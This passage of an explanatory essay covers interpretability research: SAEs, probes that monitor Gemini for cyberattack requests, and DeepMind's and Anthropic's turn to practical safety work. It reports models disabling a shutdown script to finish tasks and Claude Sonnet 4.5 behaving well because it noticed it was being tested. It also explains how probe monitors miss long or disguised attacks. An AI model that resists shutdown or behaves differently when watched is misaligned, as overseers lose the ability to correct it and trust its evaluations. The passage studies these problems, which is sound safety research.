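Nanda replied he had not changed his mind because of this experiment alone. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had proved to have many flaws, and the few successes were in niche settings or in discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them should not have been so hard. He would have been satisfied with a result slightly below the dense probe's, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. His team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. Conmy said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general, which is closer to the conclusion Marks thought the evidence supported.

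Marks seems right about the sparse probes, and Smith and colleagues concede in the post that they are no longer sure even an ideal SAE should win. But his objection doesn't cover the test on reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reconstruct activations without loss, so the drop of 0.048 comes from a fault in these particular SAEs. The drop is fairly small, so most of the case for the decision rests on the wider evidence.

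Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person read the descriptions of a probe's latents and remove those that look irrelevant. He had used this approach on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Removing the latents related to gender reduced the bias without any data that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, but he still thinks interpretability could be valuable wherever it is hard to collect data that separate the intended signal from a misleading one.

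### Discovery and the entity-recognition project

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer an explanation for why SAEs fail at some tasks and succeed at others. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept in advance and the method has to act on it. SAEs do better when the researcher is looking for concepts they don't already know, such as what makes people click on some headlines more than others.

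The best example from Nanda's circle is a MATS project on why models make things up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each Gemma Scope latent, at every layer, was active for known and unknown entities. To find latents that worked across all four types of entity, they ranked each latent by its worst result on any type.

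One top-ranked latent activated on unfamiliar names of all types, including the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". Another activated on familiar names. The researchers then steered the chat version of the 2B model with these latents while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities, using random latents as the control. Increasing the "unknown" latent made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that latent's direction from the weights made it decline far less often. Increasing the "known" latent could make it invent facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

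The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, normally retrieve facts from the position of the name. Steering with the "unknown" latent made these heads attend less to the name, so they retrieved less information from it. In a separate search of an older Gemma model, the researchers found a latent that activated on text about undisclosed information and predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

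Steering a model into refusing and into inventing facts is much stronger evidence than a plausible description. Still, the project began with entities already sorted into known and unknown, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for. A linear probe trained on the same labels might have found a similar direction. The SAEs added separate latents for familiar and unfamiliar names, which anyone can look up and check on other text. These latents came from SAEs trained on the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

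### SAEs in late 2026

SAEs are still widely used, mostly for exploration. A November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, calls them a standard tool with systematic failure modes and recommends linear probes when the researcher already knows which concept matters. One of these failure modes is instability. When researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match.

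Newer SAEs have not overturned the 2025 results. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older designs on a popular benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The steering result has weakened more. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents by checking them against Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic. Steering with these latents worked almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. But choosing latents this way gives up the SAE's advantage of not needing labelled data.

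*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) added to the old doubt about whether latents are a model's real concepts. It tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, despite explaining 71% of the variation. On real models, it compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random starting values or kept close to them. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, against 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. One constrained version could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning. Even so, the results suggest that a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts.

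SAEs can also help check the probes that outperform them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to analyse a truthfulness probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the same model and layer that Nanda's team had used. Removing latents that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing latents that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. A probe can therefore detect a property accurately while relying largely on signals that have little effect on what the model does.

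Goodfire's researchers now argue that learned dictionaries are unnecessary because a model's own neurons are interpretable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting strong positive and strong negative responses separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

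If this holds up, neurons have an advantage over SAEs. They are already part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary to train. But distinguishing text that strongly activates a neuron from random text is a fairly easy test, and SAE features also had convincing descriptions in 2024. The harmful-intent experiment required more than that, and good descriptions of neurons do not show that neurons would do better on it than SAEs did.

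## The turn to practical safety problems, 2025–2026

In December 2025 Nanda's team used its experience with SAEs to set out a general policy, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* first points to the slow progress of full reverse-engineering. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes tests of cause and effect hard to interpret. Models have also begun to cheat on tasks, deceive people and notice when someone is testing them, so researchers can now study behaviour that was once hypothetical. To avoid mistaking an interesting result for progress, the team wants researchers to use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researcher that the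 goal is closer.

The team's motivating example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed 0% misaligned behaviour on existing tests, largely because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

Under this policy, the team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invents new ones only when those fail. It aims to know within two weeks whether a line of exploration is working. A companion post from Google DeepMind, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, suggests applying the policy to problems such as explaining why a model misbehaved, monitoring models with little compute and changing what they learn in training. The team or its MATS scholars have tried all three.

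### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In one much-discussed experiment, a model solves mathematics problems in a computer terminal, running a command to get each one. The instructions warn it that the computer will shut down after one of these commands, before it has finished the set. The terminal also contains the shutdown script, which models sometimes disable. This looks like self-preservation, and some models do it even when the prompt includes the words "please let us shut you down".

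The team began its investigation by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. Gemini seemed to be stuck between instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. To test this explanation, the team changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time. The team concluded that the model had simply been confused, and stopped without examining its activations.

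If Gemini had a drive to keep running that was strong enough to override instructions, a clearer instruction should not have stopped it. The result is therefore good evidence against such a drive in this setting, but it can't rule out a weaker preference for staying on that affects Gemini's behavior only when instructions conflict. A useful control would replace the shutdown with some other interruption to the work. If Gemini evaded that equally often, there would be no need to suppose that it cared about being shut down in particular. Complying "every time" also doesn't establish a failure rate of zero, since even 100 compliant runs out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

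The finding does not hold for every model. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which OpenAI specialises for programming, occasionally resist even with the clarified prompt. The team guesses that these models treat the script as a coding puzzle, but it could not check because the models are closed.

The companion post describes the study as a first attempt at an easier version of a problem the team expects to matter more. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, its developer needs to know whether the model was scheming or confused, because scheming calls for an alarm and a thorough fix, while confusion calls for a much smaller correction. The team wants to gather evidence about one such incident at a time, which is far more achievable than proving that a model is aligned in general.

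### Probes that monitor Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to try to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, whereas having a second language model check every request may double a company's costs. Detecting these requests is hard because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

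The probes were trained on short prompts, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens. To test long inputs, the team buried requests in whole code repositories. The simplest probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/9,000 of the tokens averaged. This probe missed 99% of the long attacks. A dense linear probe, by contrast, had looked almost perfect on the harmful-intent task of 2025.

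An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. If token j has a score s_j and a relevance r_j, the probe computes

score = Σ exp(r_j) s_j / Σ exp(r_j)

This helps less as prompts get longer. Suppose a prompt has ten attack tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the attack tokens receive 91% of the total weight, but in one of 900,000 they receive about 1%. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, although such probes had been described in the companion post weeks earlier as particularly effective on long texts.

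The team's MultiMax design avoids dilution by using the highest token score instead of an average. It adds up the maximum scores from several heads, each of which detects a different pattern. But a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly by accident. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. The MultiMax probe missed almost no long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long, ordinary prompts.

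A compromise, the "max of rolling means" probe, worked better. It takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A short attack can still stand out, but a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm. The team also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to search for probe designs, and it found one that performed about equally well.

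| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
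| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting suits a company whose users are nearly all harmless, but it also makes the probes look closer to Gemini than they are at catching determined attackers. In the "rewritten" test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each attack as part of a story, the max-of-rolling-means probe missed twice as many attacks as Flash did. But on a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

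Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperformed all the language models, but in their own results both Flash and Pro outperformed every probe. Their stronger claim is that the probes run at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model monitor. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the length problem but made training 22 times as expensive.

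Probes and language models also work well together. In a cascade, the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash still had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

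Drawing on these findings, Google DeepMind has since added probes for cyberattack misuse to the public versions of Gemini. This project has gone further towards a product than any of the team's other practical projects. The work did not require understanding how Gemini represents an attack, and the probes do little against attackers who adapt to them.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, two MATS scholars supervised by the team, wanted to influence what a model learns during training, whereas monitoring catches bad requests after training has finished. Training data sometimes contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The scholars' proxy task was an extreme case, in which every training example contained the cue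 and they could not change the data.

Their first ideas failed, including one that removed unwanted concepts from the gradients. The method that worked, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes them from the activations instead. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, CAFT replaces each activation x with

x − (x · u) u

With x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the overlap x · u is 2. Subtracting 2u from x gives the new activation (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. When there are several concepts, CAFT removes the whole space that their directions span. Later layers cannot use the removed concepts during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the data another way.

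The scholars used CAFT to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in general. A related method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted concept during training, which puts less pressure on the model to learn it, and leaves it out afterwards.

CAFT requires a researcher to first identify the concept to remove, and removing a direction helps only if the model doesn't represent the same thing elsewhere. The team also expects any method of this kind to fail under enough training pressure. It is most hopeful about cases where two solutions fit the data about equally well and a small push can decide between them. Better training data remains a strong alternative, and a developer would have to change its standard training code to use CAFT.

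### What reasoning models learn

Older interpretability tools work poorly on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. A model with 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps when it produces one token, but about 100,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens. It also chooses each token partly at random, which blocks methods that trace influence through gradients.

Some of the team's scholars therefore study whole sentences instead of activations. To measure a sentence's importance, they have the model finish the problem 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. If, say, 40 of the first set and 85 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence raises the chance of success by 45 percentage points.

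Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also MATS scholars, studied what training adds to a reasoning model by comparing its predictions for each token with those of the base model it came from. The predictions mostly matched, but there were big differences at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check or abandon an approach. When the scholars supplied the "Wait" themselves, the base model continued fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times.

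They tested the idea by building a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and the reasoning model is used only as a classifier to detect when to backtrack. At those moments, a steering vector pushes the base model to backtrack. The team reports in its essay that the hybrid recovered "a substantial chunk" of the reasoning model's performance.

The experiment is more convincing than the comparison of predictions because it puts the observation to a test it could have failed. However, knowing when to backtrack is a large part of the skill, since a model that backtracks too rarely gets stuck and one that does it too often keeps returning to the same steps. The classifier may also detect that a step is wrong, in which case the hybrid gets some of the reasoning model's mathematical judgement as well as its timing.

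The team has also looked for odd behaviour in the training of Gemini 3 Pro, Google's frontier model. It used language models to search transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks. The transcripts showed some awareness of being tested and apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The team says the work was much less productive before it settled on a goal.

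### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that important discoveries rarely have a known use in advance. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its practical effects, especially effects within ten years. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, replied with an essay, *In Defense of Curiosity*.

The team concedes that this might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It argues that many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next one to join will probably do more good on a practical problem. The two-week limit is also flexible, since a researcher who sees progress can decide to continue.

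Some of the best evidence for Ngo's side comes from the essay itself. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not for reaching one. A MATS project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two before it found a direction in the activations that seems to track the model's assistant character. This led to practical tests, such as whether strengthening that direction makes the model harder to jailbreak. The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to find. That is a fair reason for most people to keep the limit, but the field would have missed a good result if this project had followed it.

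Ngo and Rohin Shah then argued about the more basic question of what safety research should aim for. Ngo wants research based on principles, so that if it works, people will know beforehand that it has worked. Shah thinks most progress is piecemeal and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could tell in advance that they would. Anyone who thinks safety requires such assurance will find the team's approach inadequate even if its projects succeed.

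Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. The Sonnet 4.5 result may have a similar flaw, because the steering vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this but agrees that researchers must check. It generally recommends continuing to look for ways the proxy fails, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal. For example, testing the Gemini probes only on short prompts would have hidden their worst failure.

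Another commenter questioned the team's preference for studying natural behaviour in current models. One simple way to extract a secret is to start the model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This works well today, but a more capable model may recognise the trick. The commenter would therefore train a model to recognise it and see which methods still work. The team's side accepted such artificial models for testing a specific prediction, but not for open-ended exploration, where a researcher might only discover quirks of the artificial training. Both positions seem reasonable for different stages of a project.

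The approach also suits a company that sells AI. The team denies that it needs to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has considerable freedom to pursue long-term goals. It also says that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach. Their agreement is better evidence against a commercial motive than the team's own denial. Still, even a sincere team may find that some safety problems, such as detecting cyberattacks, are easier for a company to support with data, engineers and a route into a product.

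### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

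Both teams have moved away from complete understanding as their main goal and want to explain particular incidents. Anthropic's recent cases include cyberattacks by its models on real systems, which are more serious than a disabled script in a test. Some researchers are more optimistic about complete understanding. Cammarata, for example, thinks people can already understand most of a language model's neurons.

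The two teams give different reasons for the shift. DeepMind's essay emphasises disappointment with earlier methods, especially SAEs. Lindsey begins by saying that present-day safety work increasingly needs interpretability. Anthropic also gives basic science a larger explicit role, including the study of how models think and how training generalises.

They also wrote a year apart. In 2025 DeepMind's team found written reasoning remarkably useful but warned that changes in training could make it less reliable. Lindsey later reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The method that settled the Gemini shutdown case may therefore work less well on newer models, which strengthens the argument for tools that read activations.

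Anthropic has built one such tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The design resembles an SAE with a passage of text in place of the latents. It shares an SAE's weakness, because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. Besides measuring reconstruction, the researchers gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents outperformed the baselines. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

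This is a complicated new method with the kind of practical test that DeepMind's team had asked for, and the companion post had named translating activations into language as a promising area. This overlap doesn't establish that one team led the other. Lindsey commented on a draft of the 2025 essay, which used his group's work as its motivating example, and both teams were responding to models that had started to behave in similar ways.
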